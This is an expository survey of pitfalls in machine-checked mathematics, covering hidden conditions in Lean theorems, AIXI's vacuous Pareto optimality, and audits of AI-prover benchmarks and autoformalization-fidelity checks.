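In a short textbook version of Dudley's theorem, the only stated condition is that the process is sub-Gaussian, and the bound holds up to a constant. Zhang and colleagues observe that textbooks typically omit the integrability condition or leave the constant unspecified. The table compares the main conditions in the Lean theorem with common practice on paper.

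| Condition in Lean | Common practice on paper | Effect of dropping it in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Total boundedness: finitely many balls of any given radius cover s | Not needed, because an infinite covering number makes the bound infinite | The bound can become 0 |
| Measurability: each X_t has well-defined probabilities | Part of the term "random variable" | Almost none, because the next condition nearly implies it |
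| Integrable exponentials | Implicit in the sub-Gaussian inequality | Heavy-tailed processes count as sub-Gaussian |
| Finite entropy integral | Not needed, because an infinite bound is true but vacuous | The bound becomes 0 |
| Continuous paths: for every outcome, X_t varies continuously with t | Often replaced by a convention about the largest value | The theorem is false, even without default values |

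Total boundedness matters because the library sets the metric entropy to 0 when the covering number is infinite. For example, a process can consist of an infinite sequence of independent coin flips, each worth +1 or −1, and one point whose value is always 0, with every two points at distance 1. This process is sub-Gaussian with σ = √2, and with probability 1 some coin shows +1, so the expected largest value is 1. A ball with a radius below 1 contains only one point, so the covering number at those radii is infinite. The bound on paper is therefore infinite, but the entropy integral in Lean is 0, so without total boundedness the theorem would conclude that 1 ≤ 0.

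A totally bounded set has finite covering numbers, but they can grow so fast at small scales that the integral is infinite. The library computes the integral in a number system that includes infinity, then converts the result to an ordinary real number, which turns infinity into 0. The finiteness condition rules out an infinite integral.

The continuity condition rules out processes for which the bound is false. Let U be a number drawn at random between 0 and 1, never exactly 0, and let X_t be 1 if t = U and 0 otherwise. For any fixed t, X_t is 0 with probability 1, so the process is sub-Gaussian for every σ and the bound can be as small as we like. But the largest value is always 1. Textbooks often avoid this problem by defining the expected largest value through finite sets of points, which gives 0 here. The Lean proof instead uses continuity to replace s with a countable subset that comes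 arbitrarily close to every point of s. This also makes the largest value measurable, which is not guaranteed with uncountably many variables.

Two smaller defaults are harmless. Mathlib sets the diameter of an unbounded set to 0, so the condition that the diameter is at most D does not exclude such sets, but the condition of total boundedness does. Lean's notation for the largest value over s also includes a 0 for any point outside s. This would give the wrong answer if every value on s were negative, but the theorem requires X_t to be 0 at some point of s, so the largest value is never negative.

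### The Gaussian log-Sobolev inequality

The same library formalizes the Gaussian log-Sobolev inequality, which limits how much a function of independent standard Gaussian variables can vary if its gradient is small. For a nonnegative random quantity h, let Ent(h) be the expected value of h ln h minus m ln m, where m is the expected value of h. This is 0 when h is constant. For a continuously differentiable function f with gradient ∇f, the inequality is

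Ent(f²) ≤ 2 · expected value of ‖∇f‖²

The Lean version requires f and its gradient to have finite expected squares. The gradient condition is necessary because an infinite right side would become 0 in Lean. A bounded function with positive entropy that oscillates fast enough to make the right side infinite would then violate the inequality, although on paper it satisfies it trivially.

The Lean theorem also requires f² ln f² to be integrable, but this follows from its other conditions. Zhang and colleagues give the argument for one variable in their instructions to the AI. They approximate f by smoother functions and take a limit using Fatou's lemma, which requires nonnegative functions. Since t ln t can be negative but never falls below −1/e, adding 1/e makes it nonnegative. Their first two sets of instructions did not explain this step, and the AI failed. The third set only split off an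 easier part of the proof. The fourth set explained the step, and the AI succeeded on its first attempt with it.

The extra condition makes the formal theorem slightly weaker than it could be. The library mainly uses the inequality to bound how far a function with limited slope deviates from its mean, and that theorem does not require this condition or any other integrability hypothesis.

### Three false targets

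People can also give the AI a formal statement that is false. Zhang and colleagues report three such targets, all of which survived several rounds of the AI's own review:

- A bound that required control of the ratio N(ε)/N(2ε), which total boundedness does not provide. For instance, if K points are all at distance 1 from each other, one ball of radius 1 covers them, but balls of radius 1/2 cover one point each. The ratio is K, which can be any number.
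- A claim that at least one of several alternatives always holds, although none of them does for some values of the parameters.
- An upper bound on an integral by the area of a rectangle, which works for a decreasing function whose value at the left end sets the height, but not for one that rises and falls. The function x(1 − x) is 0 at both ends of the interval from 0 to 1, yet its integral is 1/6.

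In each case the AI kept leaving "sorry" in the proof and proposed ever larger rewrites, until a person found a counterexample to the statement. Zhang and colleagues recommend that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, look for counterexamples to any nontrivial inequality, and recheck the statement when a "sorry" persists.

They call a successful proof of a false statement the most dangerous failure they met. Their three examples are less alarming than this suggests, because Lean never accepted a proof of any of them. Trying to prove a false statement wastes time, but only a true statement that differs from the intended one can enter the library unnoticed.

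Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much human help the library's formal statements and proofs needed:

| Level | Division of work | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The AI proves the result alone | about 15% |
| Sketch-guided | A person outlines the proof and the AI fills in the details | about 30% |
| Specified | A person writes a full proof in ordinary language and the AI formalizes it | about 40% |
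| Human-critical | A person has to intervene | about 15% |

The last group includes the false targets and a few theorems whose original proof strategy was flawed. Instructions that did not point to existing lemmas failed about 70% of the time, while structured ones failed on the first attempt about 15% of the time. Newer models probably need less help, and the paper says current ones may not need pointers to existing lemmas.

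### Effects on results in use

Most of the missing conditions hold automatically where people use these theorems. If a loss is bounded, as an error rate is, its exponentials are always integrable. Sonoda and colleagues say that the conditions they had to add are routine in applications and do not change the classical bounds. The exception is heavy-tailed data, for which the sub-Gaussian assumption can fail.

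Sonoda and colleagues' own version of Dudley's theorem avoids most of the problem. It averages over the 2ⁿ possible results of n coin flips, which is a finite sum, so it needs no conditions about integrability or continuous paths. Its covering number takes a proof of total boundedness as an input, so nobody can write the expression without one. The integral starts at a positive ε, and the theorem adds 4ε to the bound to compensate, so the integral doesn't need to converge near zero. FormalSLT, a third Lean library, also states its separability and boundary assumptions explicitly.

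The theorem bounds a one-sided version of the R in the main result, without the absolute value. For a class with a single function, this version is 0, while R is positive unless the function is 0 on the whole sample. The library defines the two quantities separately and proves lemmas that connect them.

Zhang and colleagues' general error bound for least-squares regression lists several conditions that they say textbooks usually omit. Two of them require the largest average product of the noise and a function in the class to be integrable, each at a different radius. For a fixed sample of n inputs, this follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the functions have root-mean-square size at most δ on the sample, the largest average product is at most δ times the root-mean-square noise, whose expected value is at most 1. The library's theorem about linear regression therefore lists none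 of these technical conditions.

The Lean statement of that theorem instead fails to match the intended result. The theorem is meant to show that the average squared error of least squares is at most C₁σ²r/n with probability at least 1 − e^(−C₂r), where σ is now the noise level and r is the rank of the input data. A statement about rates needs the same C₁ and C₂ to work for every sample size and data set. In the Lean statement printed in the paper, "there exist C₁ and C₂" comes after the sample size, the data and the estimator, so the constants may depend on all of them.

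This makes the formal conclusion true of any estimator. Suppose σ = 1, r = 10 and n = 1,000, and an estimator ignores the data and always has an average squared error of 10¹². Setting C₁ = 10¹⁴ makes the bound 10¹², so the estimator always meets it. The constants in the proof probably do not depend on the data, since the proof uses bounds with explicit constants. If so, stating those constants in the theorem, or moving "there exist" to the front, would be enough to express the intended result.

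## AIXI's optimality, a property that every policy has

The printed Lean theorem about least squares holds for any estimator because of a slip in its wording, but a correctly worded theorem can have the same weakness. In 2002 Marcus Hutter proved that an idealised agent called AIXI is Pareto optimal, and in 2015 he and Jan Leike proved that every other agent is too.

### What AIXI maximizes

At each step, an agent chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy π is a rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment ν gives the probability of each observation and reward after each action. The value V(π, ν) is the expected total reward that π earns in ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Later rewards usually count for less in this total.

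An agent that knows its environment can simply look for the policy with the highest value. AIXI is meant for an agent that knows only that some computer program could generate its environment. Its prior favours short programs, like the one discussed for the Bayesian harm bound: each such environment has the weight w_ν = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. AIXI is the policy that maximizes the weighted average

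Σ w_ν V(π, ν)

over all these environments. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but theorists use it as a model of a very capable agent. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, argued that it is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible".

### The proof of Pareto optimality

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no policy dominates it. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proved that AIXI has this property. Suppose some policy π dominated AIXI. All the weights are positive, so

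Σ w_ν V(π, ν) > Σ w_ν V(AIXI, ν)

But AIXI maximizes this sum by definition, so π can't exist.

The proof is correct for any class of environments and any positive weights. It does not show how many other policies are also Pareto optimal.

### Two environments and two actions

Suppose there are only two environments. In environment A, an agent gets a reward of 1 forever if its first action is a, and 0 forever if its first action is b. Environment B swaps these rewards. Let A have weight 0.9 and B weight 0.1.

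| First action | Value in A | Value in B | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

An agent that maximizes the weighted average starts with a, and no policy dominates it. But no policy dominates one that starts with b either, because any policy that does better in A does worse in B. Every policy is Pareto optimal here, including one that chooses between a and b by flipping a coin.

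Adding an environment can change this. Suppose environment C gives reward 1 forever if the second action is a and 0 otherwise. The policy "a, then a" now dominates "a, then b", because it does equally well in A and B and better in C. Adding C's mirror image, which gives reward only if the second action is b, makes "a, then b" Pareto optimal again. The class of all computable environments contains the mirror image of every such environment.

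Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, turned this into a general proof. Take any policy π and suppose that a rival dominates it. The two must choose different actions after some history that both can reach, at a time when future rewards still count, since otherwise they would have the same value everywhere. Now construct a "buddy environment" for π:

1. It produces exactly the observations and rewards of that history.
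2. If the agent then takes π's action, it pays 1 forever.
3. If the agent takes any other action, it pays 0 forever.

The rival does worse than π in this environment, so it does not dominate π. The environment is computable even if π isn't, because a program for it needs to store only one finite history and one action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) extended the proof to policies that choose at random.

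A buddy environment has finitely many states, some hidden from the agent, so the theorem also holds for the much smaller class of finite-state environments with hidden states. In a narrow enough class, Pareto optimality can still exclude some policies. For example, if A is the only environment, every policy that starts with b is dominated.

### What lacks this property?

The general test is to ask which objects lack the property that a theorem establishes, starting with one that ought to lack it. For example, a chess program that resigns on its first move is Pareto optimal, because for every rival that plays on there is an environment that rewards resigning. The policy that minimizes the weighted average that AIXI maximizes is also Pareto optimal. If even the worst candidate has the property, the next step is to try to prove that everything has it.

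The test does not require reading the original proof. It would also have caught the least-squares theorem.

Hutter's 2002 paper and 2003 overview describe Pareto optimality only as "a necessary condition for an agent aiming to be optimal". That is true, but every policy meets this condition, so it cannot help to select one. The mistake is to treat the theorem as support for AIXI, as some later work still does. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) describes AIXI as Pareto-optimal and self-optimising, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) lists both among its "nice optimality results", although it later explains that AIXI can fail under a bad prior.

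### Balanced Pareto optimality and the choice of prior

Hutter also proved that AIXI has a stronger property, balanced Pareto optimality. Any policy that does better than AIXI in some environments does worse in others, and its weighted losses are at least as large as its weighted gains. With the weights fixed, the chess program that resigns may well lack this property, so balanced Pareto optimality passes the test.

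However, a policy has this property exactly when it maximizes the weighted average, which is how AIXI is defined. The theorem therefore only restates that definition. The property also depends on the weights, which are AIXI's prior. K(ν) is the length of a program in some programming language, so a different language gives different weights. The 2003 overview calls AIXI a theory without adjustable parameters and names the planning horizon as its "only significant arbitrariness".

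The choice of programming language matters little for prediction. AIXI builds on Solomonoff's method, which predicts a computable sequence of bits with at most about as many mistakes as there are bits in the shortest program that outputs the sequence. If translating programs into another language adds 7 bits, the limit rises by 7 mistakes.

For an agent that acts, the language can matter enormously. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow almost any policy they choose:

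1. Pick a computable policy π and a small number ε, such as 0.01.
2. Define an environment that behaves like the original weighted mixture as long as the agent follows π, and pays 0 forever after the first deviation.
3. Give this environment 1/ε times as much weight as the original mixture, which is 100 times for ε = 0.01.

As long as the agent follows π, the new environment and the original mixture predict the same data, so no observation changes the 100-to-1 ratio of their weights. The expected value of deviating from π is then at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. AIXI keeps following π whenever π's expected value is above 0.01, even if another action would in fact bring a reward of 1 forever. The Bayesian guardrail also blocked almost every action because of theories of this kind, which no safe experience can refute.

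If π predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI with this prior does the same, which is worse than guessing by coin flip. An agent that maximizes only its next reward avoids this problem, because a threat about later rewards doesn't affect its choices.

The dogmatic prior still gives every computable environment a positive weight. Leike and Hutter calculate that translating a program from the original language into the dogmatic one adds at most 7 bits to its length for ε = 0.01.

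The "indifference prior" is another construction, for agents with a fixed lifetime of m steps. With two actions, each program begins with m extra bits that specify the steps on which the environment swaps the actions. All patterns of swaps have equal weight, so the agent's choices don't affect its weighted average reward. Every policy therefore maximizes that average, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

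These results also affect the measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, because it scores a policy by the same weighted average. For any computable policy, including "do nothing", some prior puts its score as close to the maximum as we like. A prior can also give AIXI a low score. If 99.9% of the weight goes to an environment that gives reward 0 forever after the original AIXI's first action and reward 1 forever after any other, the original AIXI scores at most 0.001, while the best policy scores at least 0.999.

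### Is AIXI optimal by construction?

In the 2003 overview, Hutter suggested that one could regard AIXI as optimal by construction. Statisticians do something similar for slot machines with unknown payout rates. They put a uniform prior on the rates, compute the strategy with the highest expected winnings, and widely regard it as optimal, even though they chose the prior.

Calling AIXI optimal is reasonable if the prior is part of the claim. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) includes it, stating that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment, but that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior. Two developers who define the prior using different programming languages could each build an agent that is optimal in this sense, and the agents could behave in opposite ways.

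Leike and Hutter call their bad priors unnatural, and they do not show that an ordinary programming language would produce one. But nobody has satisfactorily defined which languages count as natural. In 2010, Markus Müller tried weighting languages by how easily they can simulate one another, but the equilibrium he was looking for does not exist. Another idea is to accept only languages with short translations to and from a reference language, but the reference language must still be chosen. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though it may still serve as a "gold standard" for AI.

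### Criteria that do not depend on the prior

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that objective guarantees are hard to prove for agents meant to work in a vast range of environments. The oldest candidate is self-optimization, which requires an agent's average reward to approach the best possible in every environment as the agent's lifetime grows. Hutter proved that if some policy achieves this for a class of environments, the Bayesian agent for that class does too. But no policy achieves it for all computable environments, as the 2003 overview shows with the two environments above. Whichever action an agent takes first, it gets no reward in one of them.

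Asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement. It compares the agent's expected future reward at each step with the most that any policy could still get from that point on. The agent is asymptotically optimal if the difference shrinks to zero over time in every environment in the class. An irreversible mistake therefore stops counting once it has happened.

Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI lacks this property. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while exploring gives no reward for a long time. AIXI eventually stops exploring. Another environment looks identical up to that point, but afterwards exploring leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI never discovers this, so the gap stays at 1/2. The result holds for every prior that gives all computable environments positive weight.

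Agents that explore more can do better. The table lists the main positive results and what each one assumes.

| Criterion | Requirement | Agent | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-optimization | Average reward approaches the best possible | Bayesian agent for the class | Some policy achieves this for the class |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The gap, averaged over time, goes to 0 | BayesExp | The planning horizon grows more slowly than time |
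| Asymptotic optimality in mean | The expected gap goes to 0 | Thompson sampling | None on the horizon |
| Strong asymptotic ε-optimality | In the long run, the gap is at most ε with probability 1 | AIQI | The agent's candidate predictors include the correct one for its own rewards |
| Sublinear regret | The reward lost per step, compared with the best policy from the start, goes to 0 | Thompson sampling | Mistakes become cheap to recover from, and the horizon grows more slowly than time |

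The planning horizon is the number of steps that contain nearly all of the weight on future rewards. If each reward counts 1% less than the one before, the first 459 steps contain 99% of the weight.

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore proposed in 2013, explores for a whole horizon whenever it expects to learn enough. Thompson sampling draws an environment from the posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for one horizon, and then draws again. Leike proved that this version of Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class of environments, but the proof still assumes realizability, meaning that the class contains the true environment. Leike also showed that it can keep making serious mistakes forever, although they become ever rarer.

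The newest result in the table is from *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Its agent, AIQI, has no model of its environment and predicts its own future rewards directly. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but takes a random action a fixed fraction of the time. The randomness matters because no deterministic policy can bring the gap permanently below any number under 1/4 in all computable environments.

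AIQI's main assumption is a self-referential form of realizability. One of its candidate predictors must give the right probabilities for the rewards AIQI will earn, but those rewards depend on AIQI's behavior, which depends on the predictors. Kim and Lee show that the assumption can be met with a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. They also prove a similar result for Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own actions, without the special assumptions an earlier proof needed.

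### Traps

Asymptotic optimality isn't trivial, since AIXI doesn't satisfy it, but some disastrous behaviour does. An agent whose first action in environment A is b gets reward 0 forever. No policy could do better from then on, so the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value is zero, and the agent counts as asymptotically optimal in A.

The criterion even pushes agents towards such traps. An agent has to try a dangerous-looking action to be sure that it doesn't lead to reward, so Leike concludes that in classes with irreversible traps, an agent either gets caught in one or fails to be asymptotically optimal. Suppose AIQI acts at random 1% of the time and has two actions, one of which is always irreversibly fatal. It takes the fatal action with a probability of at least 0.5% per step, so it has a more than 99% chance of taking it within 1,000 steps.

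Leike's regret result avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Where that assumption holds, an agent can learn by trial and error without permanent loss. But the regret criterion still concerns only the limit, so an agent that did nothing for its first billion steps could satisfy it.

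## Machine-checked theorems with empty or trivial statements

Checking Hutter's proof in Lean would not have revealed that every policy is Pareto optimal. Theorems with almost nothing to prove are the easiest to get a proof checker to accept. AI systems now write many formal statements as well as proofs, so researchers have begun to measure how many of those statements are trivial, contradictory or different from what people meant.

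### Transformers as Bayesian networks

Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, presents a Lean theorem that every "sigmoid transformer" performs belief propagation, whatever its weights. Belief propagation is an algorithm for combining evidence about many connected claims. Each claim has a probability, and in each round the algorithm updates it using the probabilities of neighbouring claims. Suppose a claim starts at 50%, and two independent pieces of evidence would separately move it to m₀ and m₁. Bayes' rule then gives

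σ( logit(m₀) + logit(m₁) )

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) and σ, the sigmoid function, reverses it. For m₀ = 0.8 and m₁ = 0.4, the result is about 0.73.

In the theorem, a transformer layer gathers two such values through attention and computes

σ( w₀ logit(m₀) + w₁ logit(m₁) + b )

where w₀, w₁ and b can be any numbers. (The paper's general description of this part of a transformer has no logit step, so the formula already builds in some of Bayes' rule.) Coppola then constructs an "implicit factor graph" from the weights. Each token becomes a node, the attention pattern supplies the connections, and w₀, w₁ and b supply the rule for combining evidence. "Weighted belief propagation" on this graph means applying that rule. The theorem is that the transformer's computation equals weighted belief propagation on its own implicit graph. If we replace the defined terms with their definitions, both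 sides are the same formula.

Critics say the Lean proof is just `rfl`, which Lean accepts when two expressions are equal by definition. Coppola calls the proof "definitional" and says the two computations agree by construction of the graph, which supports the substance of the criticism. Here, a proof by `rfl` means that the theorem is a trivial restatement, though such a proof is not a fault in itself, since 2 + 2 = 4 has one too.

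Coppola anticipates this objection and replies that the theorem's content lies in identifying what transformers do with belief propagation. Nobody designed transformers to perform belief propagation, yet attention gathers the neighbours' values and the next step combines them. Such an identification can be useful when facts about one thing carry over to the other, but the most important fact about belief propagation, that it gives exactly the right probabilities on graphs without loops, does not carry over to transformers with arbitrary weights. With w₀ = w₁ = −1 and b = 0, the evidence above gives 0.27 instead of 0.73, so evidence for a claim counts against it. Another theorem in the paper states that exact probabilities require w₀ = w₁ = 1, b = 0 and a particular attention pattern. By that theorem, almost none of the transformers that the title calls Bayesian networks perform exact Bayesian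 inference.

The paper's other results are less trivial. It describes specific weights that would make a transformer carry out exact belief propagation. In addition, a small network with about 5,000 parameters learned to match the exact probabilities in random two-variable problems to within 0.001 on average. The trained network is evidence that a transformer can learn belief propagation in a simple case, but not that every transformer performs it.

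The claims about hallucination go even further beyond what the theorems state. Coppola defines hallucination as giving a probability that differs from the correct one for a given knowledge base, so a model that repeats a false entry in its knowledge base does not hallucinate. The abstract also asserts that scaling cannot fix hallucination, in a passage it presents as formally verified. The theorem behind this passage is that a machine with n states can react to an input symbol in at most nⁿ different ways (27 for n = 3). This count of functions is correct, but the theorem does not involve language models or truth.

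### A fair classifier that always says yes

A 2025 project for verifying machine-learning models in Lean contained a simpler example. Its fairness theorem is about a classifier that always answers "yes", as a commenter pointed out in *Show HN*, a thread started by mentalgear (2025). The theorem states that the classifier gives this answer to the same percentage of people in every demographic group, which is trivial because the percentage is always 100%.

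The theorem is uninformative because the classifier ignores its input, which makes every fact about the applicants irrelevant. A classifier that always answers "no" is equally fair. The definition of fairness itself is not empty, since a bank that approves 60% of applicants from one group and 40% from another doesn't meet it. A useful theorem would cover a classifier that treats applicants differently, which would require assumptions about how the groups differ.

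### An audit of five benchmarks

A benchmark for AI provers is a collection of formal statements without proofs, and a prover's score is the share it proves. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench, which range from school competitions to university mathematics. The audit covered 13 collections, including revised and copied versions, with 10,318 statements in total, many of them duplicates.

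Automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 have a mechanical certificate that the statement is false, that its assumptions are contradictory, or that the file assumes something without proof. (One sentence in the paper gives 399, but the rows of its table add up to 398.) Exactly half of the 398 are axioms in ProverBench, and a prover could cite them instead of proving anything.

The larger number is a count of warnings, some of which are harmless. One statement can also trigger several checkers and appear in several collections. When the researchers examined 55 ProverBench warnings by hand, they judged 42 to be real issues.

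One CombiBench problem shows how a small slip can leave a theorem without content. Take an infinite word made of the letters a and b that repeats with minimal period N, where N is greater than 2ⁿ and n is at least 1. A finite word U is "ubiquitous" if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all occur in the infinite word. The task is to prove that at least n ubiquitous words exist. For example, …aabaabaab… has minimal period 3. For n = 1, the word "a" is ubiquitous, because aa, ab and ba all occur.

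The formal version expressed minimality as "no N′ smaller than N is a period". In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and every word has period 0, because shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged. Since N is at least 3, the condition also applies to N′ = 0, so no word can satisfy it.

The theorem is therefore vacuously true, and a few lines of Lean prove it without any reasoning about words. Almost the same lines would prove that there are a million ubiquitous words. Testing the assumptions on …aabaabaab… would have revealed the contradiction at N′ = 0. Requiring N′ to be greater than 0 fixes the statement, and CombiBench has since corrected it.

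### How the checkers work

The checkers are small Lean programs that examine a statement without needing a proof of it. The table lists the main ones.

| Checker | What it does | What a hit means |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuity | Tries to derive a contradiction from the assumptions | The theorem is vacuously true |
| Counterexample | Tries small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10, that meet the assumptions but not the conclusion | The theorem is false |
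| Axiom | Looks for claims that the file assumes without proof | A prover may be able to cite the claim |
| Unguarded operation | For each division a/b, tries to prove from the assumptions that b is not 0 | A default value may change the meaning |
| Unused variable | Looks for "for every x" where x does not appear in what follows | Someone may have copied the wrong text or left out a condition |

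If either of the first two checkers finds a contradiction or counterexample, the result is conclusive. A failed search doesn't show that none exists, because the contradiction may take more steps to derive than the program tries, or the smallest counterexample may be larger than any value it tests.

The division checker looks for a proof that the divisor is not 0, rather than for a particular phrase. If a theorem assumes that b is positive, the checker can infer that b is not 0 and gives no warning. Similar checkers cover square roots, logarithms and subtraction of natural numbers. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers returns 0 when the true answer would be negative.

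The formal version of one FormalMath problem is false because of how Lean handles subtraction. The problem defines M as the set of numbers a² + 1 and N as the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, for positive whole numbers a and b, and claims that M is a proper subset of N. In ordinary arithmetic this is true, since M is {2, 5, 10, …} and N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …}. In Lean, b² − 4b is 0 for b = 1, 2 and 3, so N becomes {5, 10, 17, …} and no longer contains 2, which is in M.

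None of these programs can detect when a formal statement is true and sensible but differs from the intended one. To look for such mismatches, Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave language models the informal and formal versions of 92 problems and asked them to check for six types of error. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning detected 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. Such a model can narrow down what people need to review, but it can't replace human reviewers.

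Software verification has the same problem, because people can write specifications that no program could meet. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents write verified software, lets agents submit a machine-checked proof that a task is defective. An agent can prove that the reference program violates its specification, that no program can satisfy one of the requirements, or that several requirements can be satisfied separately but not together. Without this option, a benchmark would count an impossible task as the agent's failure.

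### How corrections change prover scores

A false statement lowers a prover's score, because nobody can prove it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 unprovable statements, corrected them by hand and tested two provers from 2025 on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 of the corrected statements and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2.

Statements that are too weak make a benchmark easier. One ProofNet exercise asks for a proof that any group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p dividing 312. The formal version omitted the requirement that p be a prime dividing 312. Setting p = 1 gives the subgroup that contains only the identity element, which is normal in every group, so the exercise becomes trivial. ProofNet#, a corrected version of ProofNet, strengthens such statements, and the tested provers scored lower on it.

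One benchmark can contain both kinds of error, and their effects on the overall score can partly cancel, so a plausible score is no evidence that the individual statements are sound. Flaws in the checking software can also inflate scores, so evaluations need an up-to-date version of Lean and a strict independent check.

Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, audited the proofs that the developers of three AI provers had released. Their software makes four checks and combines them into a single score, called Faithful-Pass:

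- It lists the axioms that each proof depends on.
- It searches the proof for forbidden commands.
- It looks for a counterexample to the statement.
- It estimates how closely the formal statement matches the informal problem.

None of the 635 proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B contained a "sorry" placeholder, and all but eleven depended only on Lean's kernel and standard axioms. The other eleven, all from Kimina, also required trust in Lean's compiler. But the alignment check flagged 15.2% of the DeepSeek items on the miniF2F test set as mismatched with the informal problem. The check relies on a language model's measure of similarity, so it gives only a rough estimate, though its estimate came within 1.2 percentage points of a rate based on expert judgements.

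The miniF2F "proofs" released for the third prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, were the benchmark's own statements with "sorry" in place of each proof. The reported score may still be correct, but outsiders had no proofs to audit.

### When a proof is suspiciously easy

A very short proof can reveal a faulty statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how the AI system Aristotle solved a formal version of a problem posed by Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended, but nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

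Porto (2026) turned this idea into a filter in *Beyond Correctness*. The study's software estimates whether a theorem is new, and one step tests whether it is trivial. That step runs six of Lean's automatic proof methods on the statement in turn, with a limit of 10 seconds for each of the first five and 30 seconds for the last. If any of them succeeds, the software labels the theorem trivial.

However, a statement with an easy proof can still have content. One of the six methods has a built-in shortcut for proving that the square root of 2 is irrational, a famous theorem of Greek mathematics, so Porto disables that method for any statement about irrational numbers. The result also depends on how someone formalized the theorem. The last method can prove one formal version of a theorem within seconds but need many times longer than the limit for another. The filter measures how easily Lean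 can prove a particular wording, so a person still has to decide whether the theorem has any content.

### How often fidelity checks accept a wrong statement

Language models often produce formal statements that Lean accepts but that do not match the original. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) introduced a collection of 3,752 machine-written formalizations with human verdicts, which judged only 1,142 (about 30%) equivalent to the informal statement. Newer models probably do better, but these figures show that compiling is weak evidence that a formal statement matches the original.

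Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, compared several ways to detect such mismatches. Their own method combines three checks and rejects a statement if any of them raises an alarm:

1. One language model compares the Lean statement with the original. Another translates the Lean code back into English without seeing its comments, and a judge compares that translation with the original.
2. Where possible, a program evaluates the formula at sample points to see whether the claim holds numerically.
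3. A vacuity check tests whether a trivial method such as `rfl` proves the statement. If a complete proof exists, the check also replaces the conclusion with an arbitrary, meaningless one. A proof that still works never used the conclusion, so the assumptions are probably contradictory.

For each method, the table shows the percentage of accepted statements that were wrong and, in brackets, the percentage of correct statements that were rejected. FLMF is a library of formulas that Mei and Douglas are building, and Beyond Compilation contains graduate-level problems. The first row follows from the number of wrong statements in each collection.

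| Method | FLMF | Beyond Compilation | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 61.4% (0%) | 30.2% (0%) | 55.6% (0%) |
| Three combined checks | 4.8% (45.1%) | 1.9% (38.4%) | 9.2% (14.7%) |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 15.7% (17.6%) | 4.4% (11.4%) | 14.8% (8.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 31.0% (12.1%) | 9.2% (3.3%) | 21.4% (0.6%) |
| LeanScorer, which judges each part separately | 10.8% (54.4%) | 4.0% (31.4%) | 12.6% (27.6%) |
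| FormalAlign, a trained scoring model | 42.1% (75.8%) | 35.3% (63.3%) | 80.0% (97.5%) |

FormalAlign does worse than accepting every statement, the natural baseline, on two of the three collections. The combined method lets through the fewest errors, but on FLMF it also rejects nearly half of the correct statements. That is acceptable if a person or another program reviews the rejections. FLMF also favours the method, because Mei and Douglas developed the method on that library and modelled some of the wrong statements on errors they had already encountered.

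The vacuity check caught one error in FLMF that every other method missed. It concerns the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function from optics, that have positive real and imaginary parts. The source lists these zeros in order of distance from the origin, but the Lean version assumed a sequence containing all of them in order of increasing real part. No such sequence exists, because some zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so none has the smallest real part and could come first. The assumptions therefore contradict each other, although each looks plausible and the language models judged the translation faithful.

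A formal statement can also faithfully translate a false claim. One Beyond Compilation problem asserts that an approximation error is at most C|z|^(m+1) for every whole number m, with the same constant C for all m. The numerical check found that the exponential function violates this. For m = 1, the claim becomes |z| ≤ C|z|², which fails when 0 < |z| < 1/C. Every other method accepted the statement. The numerical check flagged 41 statements in that collection that were labeled "correct", and experts found real defects in all 41, most of them in the original problems.

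The vacuity check was much less precise. On three outside collections it raised 39 alarms, and reviewers dismissed 21 of them as false. Many legitimate identities have trivial proofs, so an alarm is only a reason to look at the statement.

### Errors in statements that people wrote and reviewed

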